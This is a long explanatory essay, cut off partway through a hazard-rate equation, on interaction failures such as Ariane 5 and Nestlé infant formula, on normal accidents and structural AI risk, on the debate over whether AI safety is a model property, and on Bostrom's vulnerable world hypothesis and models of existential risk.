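# Technologies that are safe in isolation and disastrous in society, and how such failures are found

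## What it means for a technology to be safe in isolation

A technology is safe in isolation when it meets its safety requirements in tests that leave out the social setting in which people will use it. Crash tests for cars and benchmarks for AI models are tests of this kind. They find many problems, but a product can pass all of them and still do serious harm once families, firms or governments adopt it. An interaction failure is serious harm that arises from how a technology interacts with people, institutions or other systems, even though the technology works as specified. Safety engineers, sociologists and AI governance researchers have all studied such failures, largely in separate literatures. Each field examines the sociotechnical system, which consists of a technology and the people, organisations, rules and incentives that shape its use.

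### Two cases: Ariane 5 and infant formula

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The trouble began in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and motion. Engineers had reused the system, with almost the same software, from the Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in a routine that aligns the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, this routine kept running for some 40 seconds after lift-off, a leftover of a feature that let ground staff restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 had no use for the feature, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. The routine calculates a number that depends on horizontal velocity and converts it into a 16-bit integer, which cannot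 exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number could not reach that limit in the first 40 seconds. Ariane 5 gains horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number overflowed. The unit then reported a failure and shut down its processor, as its specification required after any error. The backup unit, running identical software, had shut down a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket veered, and aerodynamic forces broke it up.

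Engineers had tested the unit rigorously, even beyond the environmental conditions they expected on Ariane 5. They had never tested it on Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's requirements. In 1992 the project also decided to keep the real units out of its full flight simulations, partly because it considered them already fully qualified. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted that the arguments for this decision were technically valid, but concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault. When investigators later ran a simulation with the actual trajectory, the whole chain of events recurred.

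Infant formula has a similar history. It feeds a baby adequately when prepared with clean water and in the right concentration. From the 1960s, as sales in rich countries declined, manufacturers promoted it heavily in poorer ones, sometimes through saleswomen in nurses' uniforms who handed out free supplies in maternity wards. Many families who took it up had only water from unprotected wells or surface sources to mix it with. A mother who starts feeding her baby formula early may also stop producing milk, which makes the choice hard to reverse.

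Public health officials attributed a million or more deaths a year to formula, but their figures came from models or informal estimates. Anttila-Hughes, Fernald and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality from Nestlé’s Marketing of Infant Formula in Low and Middle-Income Countries*, a working paper that they last revised in January 2025, looked for causal evidence. They took the dates at which Nestlé, the market leader, entered each country from its annual reports to investors, and matched them to household surveys covering 2.6 million births in 38 countries. Nestlé entered 18 of these countries during the period, and the other 20 served as controls. The comparison runs between siblings, and in simplified form it is:

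effect of entry = (change in infant mortality between earlier and later siblings where Nestlé entered) − (the same change over the same years where it did not)

Siblings share a mother and usually a home, and the median gap between births was only 29 months, so comparing them removes most other influences on a child's survival. The researchers ran the comparison separately for households with clean and unclean water. With unclean water, infant deaths rose by 19.4 per thousand births in the five years after Nestlé's arrival, an increase of 27 percent. With clean water, the estimate was 3.6 per thousand, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that formula did not kill mainly by displacing breast milk, which would have raised deaths in both groups. Among households with unclean water, the effect was concentrated among less educated mothers.

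The obvious worry about this design is that Nestlé did not choose its markets at random. Anttila-Hughes and colleagues found that population and income predicted where the company went, but infant mortality did not. To explain the results, a hidden cause would also have to raise deaths just after Nestlé's entry, and only in homes with bad water. The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern. The current version implies about 212,000 deaths in 1981, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 114,000 to 310,000. An earlier version, which the Center for Global Development presented at an event, put the figure at roughly 66,000. Press coverage from 2018 on co-author Paul Gertler's page for the study reported 9.4 extra deaths per thousand births, less than half the present estimate, but with the same difference between homes with clean and unclean water. The study measures only deaths,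 so it cannot show whether formula made babies ill in homes with clean water.

Instructions alone may not make a technology safe for people who lack what they need to follow them. In rural Uganda, a health programme gave formula to mothers with HIV, who can pass on the virus by breastfeeding, and counselled them on how to prepare it. Fewer than 4 percent of households had tap water. According to *Survival of Infants Born to HIV-Positive Mothers, by Feeding Modality*, the formula-fed infants died at more than six times the rate of the breastfed infants, and no larger a share of them survived free of HIV.

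### A test for interaction failure

The two cases suggest testing whether the product met its specification and whether a different social setting would have prevented the harm. "Setting" here covers the users, their incentives, the institutions around them and the services they depend on, such as water supply. A ban does not count as a different setting, because no product does harm if nobody uses it.

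Formula clearly meets both conditions. The powder was what it was supposed to be, and households with clean water show that the harm depended on the setting, which includes the advertising that falsely presented formula as better than breast milk. Ariane 5 is a less clear case. The unit's new setting was primarily another rocket, and the investigators attributed the loss to errors of specification and design. But the unit followed the specification its supplier received, and that specification was wrong for Ariane 5 because of how several organisations had divided up their work. If one of them had been responsible for checking the unit's limits against the new trajectory, it would probably have found the mismatch before launch.

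Asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were not safe in isolation, although they are often grouped with technologies that were. Asbestos resisted fire, and CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were neither flammable nor acutely toxic. But early tests missed the physical harm that both could do. Asbestos fibres cause cancer and scarring in the lungs of people who inhale them, and CFCs release chlorine that destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere, regardless of who releases them or why. Better science about the material itself could have revealed either danger. Milk powder, by contrast, becomes dangerous when mixed with contaminated water from a village well, and no analysis of the powder could have revealed the state of the well. Asbestos is a less clear case than CFCs, because enclosure and protective equipment reduce exposure.

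Some disasters fail the test because the technology itself was defective. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, gave several patients massive overdoses. The Online Ethics Center's *Therac-25 Socio-technical Analysis* treats safety as a property of the whole technical and social system. It points to unreported hospital accidents and to a camera that staff had left unplugged, so that the operator could not see a patient in distress. These failures made matters worse, but the machine's software was also faulty.

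### Reliability, emergence and normal accidents

Reliability is the probability that a component will do what its specification requires over a given time. Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm, and a system can have one without the other. Ariane's inertial unit shut down as its specification required, and the rocket was lost. A nuclear reactor that shuts down at every doubtful reading is an unreliable source of electricity but may be fairly safe. The usual remedy for unreliability is a spare, which helps when hardware breaks at random but not when both copies share a design error.

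Engineers describe safety as an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to a whole system and depends on how the parts interact. A traffic jam is emergent in the same sense, since nobody could find it by inspecting the cars one at a time. Nancy Leveson, a leading safety engineer at MIT, said in remarks reported by the trade magazine Control, "Increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed." *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to AI, where benchmarks also test a component.

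*Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article by the sociologist Charles Perrow, summarises his theory of "normal accidents". The theory holds that the systems most prone to accidents nobody could have foreseen are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in unexpected ways, for instance because one component serves several functions or operators have only indirect information about the system's state. It is tightly coupled when its steps must follow a fixed order, there is little slack, and one event triggers the next too fast for anyone to step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, because the water cannot be stopped if it fails, but the reason for the failure is clear. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can replace an absent teacher and most mistakes can be dealt with later. Nuclear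 power plants are both complex and tightly coupled, as are military early-warning systems, which have a history of false alarms.

Perrow developed the theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things went wrong, three of which had happened before, and the staff could easily have dealt with any of them alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made the situation worse, and over half of the reactor core melted. Perrow calls such accidents normal because they are an inescapable part of the system, even if they are very rare. More effort does not eliminate them, partly because tight coupling requires quick decisions from the centre, whereas only the people closest to the machinery can make sense of an unexpected interaction. He therefore recommends that societies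 abandon, shrink or redesign the systems with the greatest potential for catastrophe.

High reliability theory, which competes with Perrow's, holds that training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level can keep dangerous systems under control. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear arsenal and found more support for Perrow's. Perrow applies his theory narrowly, though, and excludes the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl because he thinks they came from large, avoidable mistakes.

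Normal accidents and interaction failures overlap but are not the same. Perrow's normal accidents usually start with small component failures, whereas in an interaction failure every part works as specified. Interaction failures also don't need tight coupling, as normal accidents do. Ariane 5 was destroyed less than three seconds after the first shutdown, but the deaths from infant formula accumulated over decades, which left ample time for someone to intervene.

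### Accident, misuse and structure

Perrow's theory explains how trouble spreads through a system once it has begun, but it explains less about why sensible people build and run risky systems. That question is central to how *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) divides AI risks. Analysts had tended to sort these risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which somebody uses it unethically. The paper added structural risk, which comes from how a technology changes incentives and relations between actors and requires neither a malfunction nor a malicious user.

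The main example here is the railways before the First World War. The trains ran as intended, but according to a prominent interpretation of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example is more useful for explaining the idea than for proving it.

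The three perspectives suggest different remedies. The remedy for misuse would be to change a malicious person's motives or cut off their access, and the remedy for accidents would be a more careful engineer. A structural risk would remain about as high after either change, because someone else in the same position would face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than who set off the slide.

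Pressure from a technology's surroundings can also change the technology itself. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The company's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit at the time.

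That seems to be both an accident and a structural failure. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, argues that structure is best understood as a perspective on any risk. If so, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, though one can still ask how much incentives contributed to a given harm. Interaction failure is a different kind of concept because it describes an outcome and leaves the cause open. It can result from structural pressure or from misuse, when a malicious person uses a properly working product to harm others.

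### Whether safety can be a property of an AI model

There is disagreement over how far AI developers can prevent this kind of misuse by working on the model itself. Companies spend heavily on training their models to refuse dangerous requests and on red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output before release. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that such work is inherently limited, because whether an output is harmful usually depends on circumstances the model has no access to.

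Phishing emails trick people into opening a malicious link or file. A language model can write a persuasive email telling someone that a project deadline is close and that they must open the attachment. Nothing in that text is malicious, and the danger lies in the attachment, which the model has no access to. To rule out phishing emails, a developer would have to make the model refuse to write all emails of this sort, including marketing. Defences that act after the email is written, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, work better. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about disinformation, since a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context afterwards.

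Their essay mainly concerns misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also make exceptions for content that is objectionable however it is used, naming child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. At first they also listed intimate images made without consent, but they withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person depicted has consented. They added, however, that many developers are willing to have their models refuse all requests for nudes.

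Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied that safety is sometimes a model property, meaning that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the level of the model. Other measures belong in the surrounding system or the place of use, and choosing among them takes case-by-case judgement. He objected to blanket statements that rule out intervening in either the model or its surroundings.

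The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Neither side denies that context matters, and Narayanan and Kapoor say outright that aligning models is not useless. Their correction about intimate images comes close to O'Keefe's position. The model has no more information about consent than about the phishing attachment. Yet refusing all nudes is reasonable because it deprives legitimate users of little, while refusing all emails would be absurd because it would deprive them of a great deal. A restriction should therefore be judged by how much harmless use it destroys for the harm it prevents, which will vary by capability.

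The model's lack of context can also be reduced. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that developers verify who their users are and reserve sensitive answers for those with a legitimate need, which would supply some of the missing context. *Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, recommends combining controls on the training data, the model itself and the system around it, because each has characteristic weaknesses when used alone. The phishing example also assumes a model that writes one email on request. An AI agent that also builds the fake login page has far more information about the scheme, so there is a stronger case for expecting it to refuse.

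### If everything depends on context

One might object that "safe in isolation" is an empty phrase. The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* illustrates this objection well with a hard disk. Asking whether the disk is safe, given its error rates and expected lifetime, is nonsense according to the post, because safety belongs to what people build with the disk. The disk makes for an unsafe system if it holds the only copy of a hospital's patient records, but it may be perfectly adequate if it holds one of many copies kept in different places.

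"Safe in isolation" describes the result of a test, and that result is informative. A disk that catches fire in normal operation, for example, has a fault that matters in every hospital. The phrase misleads only when people forget the conditions of the test.

A specification can state those conditions. The one for Ariane's inertial unit did not mention the operational limits that resulted from how its software was built. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wanted to make stating such limits mandatory for every mission-critical device, and believed that doing so would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. A buyer can check a claim of safety that includes its limits, such as "safe up to this horizontal velocity" or "safe when mixed with clean water."

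However, a declaration covers only the limits that somebody has recognised. Ariane's engineers identified seven variables at risk of overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, and their reasoning was then hard to find in the project's documentation. Somebody must also compare the stated conditions with those in the place of use, and be able to act on the result. Infant formula came with directions on the label, but these were little help to mothers who could not read them or had no clean water. Public health campaigners were warning about this by the mid-1970s, and in 1984 Nestlé agreed to abide by an international marketing code. In countries Nestlé entered after that, Anttila-Hughes and colleagues still found 12.4 additional infant deaths per thousand births in households with unclean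 water.

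## The argument that power grows faster than wisdom

Several scientists and philosophers believe that societies are generally as slow to control their inventions as they were to control infant formula, and that the delay becomes more dangerous as technology improves. They describe a race between power and wisdom. Power is what a society can do with its technology, for good or harm. Wisdom is its ability to foresee the effects of that power, agree on limits and keep to them.

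### The premises

The best-known versions of the argument come from the astronomer Carl Sagan, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Toby Ord. Combined, they run as follows:

1. Power grows cumulatively, because each generation builds on the inventions of the last.
2. Wisdom grows slowly, and mostly by learning from mistakes.
3. Some technologies are now so powerful that a single mistake could cause an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects.
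4. Therefore the risk of existential catastrophe rises until wisdom catches up with power.

Human power accumulates because people pass small innovations on to their children. Ord (2020), in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, traces this process over some 200,000 years and describes how farming, modern science and industry each sped it up. Tegmark (2015), in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, writes that once technology becomes twice as powerful, people can often use it to design technology that is twice as powerful again.

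Wisdom has usually come after power. People invented fire before fire extinguishers and cars before seat belts. Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that humanity's wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". This lag was tolerable while every mistake left survivors who could learn from it. According to a statement in Stanford Magazine's *Wisdom Gap* (2012), trial and error served humanity adequately for an estimated 99.9 percent of its existence, including two world wars, so people find it hard to accept that the method no longer works.

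Ord dates the change to 1945, when nuclear weapons first made it plausible that humanity could destroy itself. He argues that earlier, natural risks must have been small. If asteroids, volcanoes and plagues had together posed a 1 percent risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving the 2,000 centuries of human history would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. He puts the total risk at around 1 percent for the twentieth century and one in six for this one. The limit on natural risk follows from the length of human history, but these two figures are his personal judgments, and he says nobody can give precise ones.

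Sagan (1994) wrote in *Pale Blue Dot* that a species that goes on accumulating "only power and not wisdom" will surely destroy itself. He imagined many civilisations across the galaxy reaching the same point. Some perish, while others set limits on what they may do and pass safely through a "time of perils", a period in which catastrophic risk is high before it falls permanently to a low level.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the three premises, because power also protects people. Sagan himself described the threatening technologies and the means of avoiding them as running "neck and neck". A society that can move asteroids could deflect one heading for Earth, but it could also send a harmless one towards Earth. The argument must therefore also assume that new technology adds to the danger faster than it adds to the protection. Sagan, Tegmark and Ord give examples that make this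 assumption believable but do not prove it.

Tegmark blames bad Nash equilibria for people's failure to act on dangers they already understand. In such a situation, nobody can do better by changing course alone, even though everyone would be better off if they all changed together. Overfishing is an example, since a crew that holds back loses its catch to the others. This explanation is close to the idea of structural risk, and it implies that better information alone won't close the gap between power and wisdom.

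### Earlier versions

The argument is older than the atomic bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell made it in *Icarus or the Future of Science* (1924), a reply to the biologist J.B.S. Haldane, who had predicted that science would make people happier. Russell feared that ruling groups would use science to increase their own power. He compared people to domestic dogs, which overeat because their wolf ancestors needed a fierce hunger to survive. Human instincts for rivalry likewise developed in conditions that science has suddenly changed, so people fight too much.

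In *The Impact of Science on Society*, Russell (1952) described a race "between human skill as to means and human folly as to ends", and suggested that humanity had survived so long only because it was too ignorant and incompetent to destroy itself. He gave agriculture as a historical example. It was as important an advance as modern industry, but in his judgment it brought slavery and large wars, raised living standards only for a small governing minority, and probably increased human misery overall.

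Ord traces worries about human survival further back, to a lecture H.G. Wells gave in about 1900. After 1945 many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb took up the subject, as did Russell and Albert Einstein, who thought only a world government could keep humanity safe.

These writers mean different things by wisdom. Russell thinks the main problem is that people want the wrong things, while Tegmark thinks it is that sensible people face bad incentives. Ord stresses maturity, coordination and foresight. The differences matter because a treaty can change incentives within a few years, but nobody knows how to make a whole population less quarrelsome.

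### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom states the argument more sharply, without the word "wisdom". He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back once drawn.

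His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. That is a lower bar than existential catastrophe. The default condition, which describes the present world, has three parts:

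- Limited preventive policing: states cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to commit an illegal act, even one that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance: the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motivations: many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

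Whether a technology is a black ball depends partly on the society that invents it, because the same device might be harmless in a world with different institutions or people.

Bostrom illustrates this with a thought experiment called "easy nukes", in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and it later turned out that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group appears ever to have had one.

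Szilard would want to keep this secret, but few other physicists would stop publishing unless he told them why, and telling them would spread the secret. Perhaps he could persuade the US government to ban nuclear physics and close the university departments. The dismissed physicists would then wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. Scientists in other countries would make the same discovery independently.

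The government would struggle to remove the ingredients, because no modern society can do without metal, pieces of glass would lie scattered across the landscape for years, and people would hide batteries. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city and could not be deterred. That is more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion, and even if most of them failed, hundreds of cities might be lost. In his optimistic scenario, people abandon the cities, give up electricity and glass, and live under constant surveillance, with execution on the spot for anyone who keeps forbidden materials. In his pessimistic scenario, order breaks down until nobody can build a bomb any more.

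Making people somewhat wiser would do little in such a world. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent. He reasons that nobody knows how many people in the residual a new technology would require before it led to devastation. The number could be anywhere from one to many thousands, with each order of magnitude about equally likely. Halving the residual shrinks it by only 0.3 orders of magnitude, so if the uncertainty spans three to six orders of magnitude, the change makes a difference in about 5 to 10 percent of cases.

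Other vulnerabilities need no unusual motives. In a scenario called "safe first strike", technology rewards whichever great power attacks first, as might have happened in the Cold War if missile submarines had been easy to track. In "worse global warming", the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one, and billions of people ruin it through ordinary activities such as driving. A technology could also carry a hidden physical danger that even well-coordinated experts would miss. American scientists expected their 1954 Castle Bravo bomb to yield six megatons, but it yielded fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. Such an accident would happen under any institutions that allowed the test, so it is not an interaction failure.

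Bostrom doubts that restricting research or changing people's preferences could provide general protection. That leaves extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He illustrates the policing by imagining everyone wearing a device around their neck with cameras and microphones, and AI software reporting suspicious behaviour to human officers. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he considers well known, and he treats the truth of his hypothesis as an open question.

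One drawback is that surveillance on this scale is itself a form of power. Ord worries that a totalitarian regime could use it to entrench itself permanently, which he would count as an existential catastrophe. A state that leaves the default condition this way becomes more capable but not necessarily wiser.

### The friendly world alternative

Many people tacitly assume that no black ball exists. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) calls this view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. Nielsen, a physicist, believed this for most of his life but now has doubts about it. He describes it as the default position among people who work in science and technology.

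The two hypotheses are not exact opposites, and Nielsen sees a continuum of positions between them. They also set different thresholds for harm. If a technology regularly killed a billion people but never threatened to kill everyone, the world would be vulnerable by Bostrom's definition but still friendly by Nielsen's.

Nielsen argues that easy ways of destroying the world could exist even though no person or natural process has stumbled on one, because chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter. Scientists who understand how matter works can search for the dangerous ones directly. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be unknown there, and the idea of it would seem absurd. But once chemists learned to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, anybody could start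 a blaze that spread across the sands and consumed everything in its path. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example still shows how a world could be vulnerable for a long time without anyone suspecting it.

He also points out that the energy released by a one-kiloton nuclear bomb would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. The scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium keeps such bombs out of most people's hands, but new production methods could weaken that barrier.

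Nielsen agrees with Bostrom that the danger depends on more than physics. Whether a new virus causes a pandemic depends on the immunity people already have. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, building codes and a fire brigade. This makes both hypotheses hard to test, because they concern all the technologies that might ever exist, combined with all the institutions that might surround them.

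The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In a blog post called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that people often warn that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or computer hacking, but that he has never seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims that the world is steadily becoming more vulnerable. It has less force against Bostrom, whose black ball could arrive without any trend before it, just as no data on bomb damage up to 1944 would have predicted Hiroshima. But a hypothesis that is compatible with any past record gets no support from that record either, and the thought experiments show only that a black ball is possible, not how likely it is.

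### How long control took for leaded petrol and CFCs

The premise that wisdom grows slowly is easier to check. One rough measure is the time between the first serious warning about a technology and effective control of it.

Companies in the United States began selling petrol with a lead additive in 1923, to stop engines from knocking. In 1924 several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning. The US Surgeon General called a conference in 1925, where public health experts warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the wider population. The government allowed sales to continue. It began to reduce the lead content in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, 71 years after the conference. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, 96 years after the conference.

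Control of CFCs came faster. According to Sagan, chemists invented them in the 1920s and 1930s, and scientists discovered in 1974 that they attack the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989 but at first required only cuts. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010, 36 years after the discovery. Sagan slightly overstates the speed of the response when he says a worldwide ban on production was going into effect within fifteen years.

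Foresight failed first with CFCs, which were in use for about four decades before anyone noticed the problem. But the warning about lead came within two years of the first sale, and almost all of the delay came from failure to agree on limits. Foresight also came late for nuclear weapons. Sagan notes that scientists did not understand the global effects of a nuclear war until 1983, 38 years after the first bomb, by which time the superpowers had built tens of thousands of warheads.

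The histories of lead and CFCs show that societies do not always bring a technology under control soon after they learn that it is harmful, but they show little more than that. Both cases are famous because they went badly, and a fair sample would include dangers that regulators dealt with so quickly that few people remember them. The delay was shorter for CFCs, but two cases are not enough to tell whether societies had become wiser by the 1970s or the problem was just easier, with fewer producers and workable substitutes.

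Both harms also built up gradually, and neither threatened to wipe out humanity. The argument depends on whether the delay is longer than the time it takes for the damage to become irreversible. The ozone layer can recover once emissions stop, so a delay of 36 years was harmful but bearable. The same delay would be fatal with a technology that could do permanent damage within five years.

### Thorstad's objection

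Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will get through the time of perils by growing wiser. The philosopher David Thorstad examines this hope in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He challenges the combination of two popular beliefs, that existential risk is now very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. He argues that the two are compatible only if the risk soon drops to a very low level and stays there. Otherwise a later catastrophe would probably destroy the long future that people hope to save by acting now.

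Risk would have to fall enormously. Thorstad takes 20 percent per century as a pessimist's estimate of current risk. He thinks a later risk of even 1 percent would make astronomical value very hard to defend, and his more favourable examples assume 0.1 or 0.01 percent, which is 200 or 2,000 times lower than the pessimist's estimate.

By this standard, Thorstad finds the appeal to wisdom "thin on details". Neither Sagan nor Ord says much about what it means to become wise, why wisdom should increase dramatically, or how the increase would cut risk so far and so soon. Bostrom has suggested that an optimist might expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudice recedes and people get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad finds this hope reasonable, but he thinks these trends are moderate and familiar and would not reduce risk nearly enough.

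In his more ambitious version, Ord treats humanity as a single, still immature agent that could acquire "civilisational virtues" such as prudence, patience, compassion and unity. A group can have properties that its members lack, so humanity might become more patient even if the average person did not. Thorstad replies that Ord gives little reason to expect this growth, and he tests two of the virtues.

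Each country now cares mainly about its own people's safety, whereas a united humanity would care about everyone's. But Thorstad notes that a country with 5 percent of the world's population already has a twentieth of the total at stake, so unity could make the problem at most twenty times as important to it. Only India and China are that large, though he says many countries are. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people and Russia less than 2, so their limits would be about 24 and nearly 60, which are still well below 200.

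A more serious weakness of the calculation is that it measures how much governments would care about the risk, not how far the risk would fall. If two rivals became one actor, or came to trust each other, they would lose their main reason for an arms race. Bostrom observes that the "safe first strike" scenario would be far less alarming if the states involved felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Unity could remove most of the danger in that scenario, but it would do much less about "easy nukes", where the danger comes from individuals whom no government controls.

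As for patience, Thorstad accepts that citizens' assemblies and official commissioners for future generations have made some governments pay more attention to the long term, particularly on climate. But he doubts that such reforms could persuade people to make great sacrifices for the distant future, and he expects voters to reject any government much more patient than they are. His argument is convincing for risks that are already small. If the risk this century is one in six, however, people alive today have a strong selfish reason to reduce it and would not need much patience.

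Thorstad leaves open that some other virtue, or several together, might be enough. His complaint is that nobody has made the case in detail.

### Whether the gap will close

The missing definition of wisdom is the easiest part of the objection to answer. In *Knowledge and Wisdom*, Russell defined wisdom as a sense of proportion, giving every important factor in a problem its due weight. He also included an awareness of the ends of life and some freedom from "the tyranny of the here and now", and he thought schools could teach wisdom to some extent. Bostrom's default condition supplies an institutional version, which is whether states can stop a small group from destroying a city, or keep an agreement when their security is at stake. The delay between warning and control is a third, cruder measure.

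Thorstad's demand for a mechanism is harder to meet. The best reply is that wisdom can grow through institutions, which can change much faster than people's characters. Tegmark points out that when natural compassion was no longer enough to make large societies cooperate, people developed laws and economic systems that changed everyone's incentives. Such changes can also last. Ord describes the task as getting risk low and then making commitments that keep it low. The treaty on CFCs did something like this for one danger without requiring the public to become unusually patient, and it has outlasted the governments that signed it.

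Slowing the growth of dangerous power would also help narrow the gap. Bostrom recommends "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. The obstacle is again incentives. Nielsen notes that markets supply too little safety because its benefits go largely to people who have not paid for it.

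This reply shows how the gap could close but gives no reason to think that it will. If power keeps compounding while wisdom keeps faltering, as the original premises suggest, the gap will widen. Thorstad similarly argues that if new inventions have made this century dangerous, the more powerful inventions of later centuries might well make those centuries more dangerous still.

Sagan and Ord argue that humanity will have a long future only if it becomes wiser, but neither predicts that it will. Sagan wrote that no one can say how it will turn out, and Ord denies that either success or failure is inevitable. Someone can accept that there is a gap between power and wisdom, on evidence such as the history of leaded petrol, and still doubt that it will ever close. That doubt undermines the claim that reducing risk today has astronomical value, but not the case for protecting people who are alive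 now. Thorstad himself allows that reducing existential risk may still be worthwhile.

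## Mathematical models of whether safety can keep pace

A few economists have turned the race between power and wisdom into equations, which makes each side's assumptions easier to see. The most developed attempt is *Existential Risk and Growth*, a working paper by Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor who writes about AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster, even though some of it is dangerous. Their conclusion in the December 2025 version is more guarded. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the rate of technological growth that minimises the risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Growth faster than that would add to the risk.

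### Hazard rates and survival

The hazard rate, written δ, is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only existential catastrophes that people cause. They cite an estimate that the natural risk is below one in 870,000 per year.

If δ is plotted against time, the area under the curve is the cumulative risk, X. The probability that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe follows from it:

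X = ∫ δ dt, from today into the indefinite future

probability of survival = e^(−X), where e is about 2.718

X can be greater than 1, so it is not a probability. A hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year for 1,000 years gives X = 1 and a 37 percent chance of survival. Another 1,000 years at the same rate brings X to 2 and the chance of survival to 14 percent. If the rate never changes, X grows without limit and the chance of survival approaches zero.

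Long-term survival is therefore possible only if X is finite, which requires the hazard rate δ to fall towards zero fast enough. A fall in proportion to 1/t is too slow, because the area under that curve is infinite, but a fall in proportion to 1/t² is fast enough. This condition is a precise version of the hope that the present is a "time of perils", a period of high risk that will pass.

### Why moving faster can be safer

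Suppose that δ depends only on the level of technology, A. "Technology" here includes protective inventions such as vaccines as well as dangerous ones such as engineered viruses, and δ reflects the balance between them at each level. If A keeps rising, humanity passes through every level once. Each level adds its hazard rate, multiplied by the time spent there, to the cumulative risk:

X = ∫ δ(A) × (1 / speed) dA, where speed is the rate at which A rises

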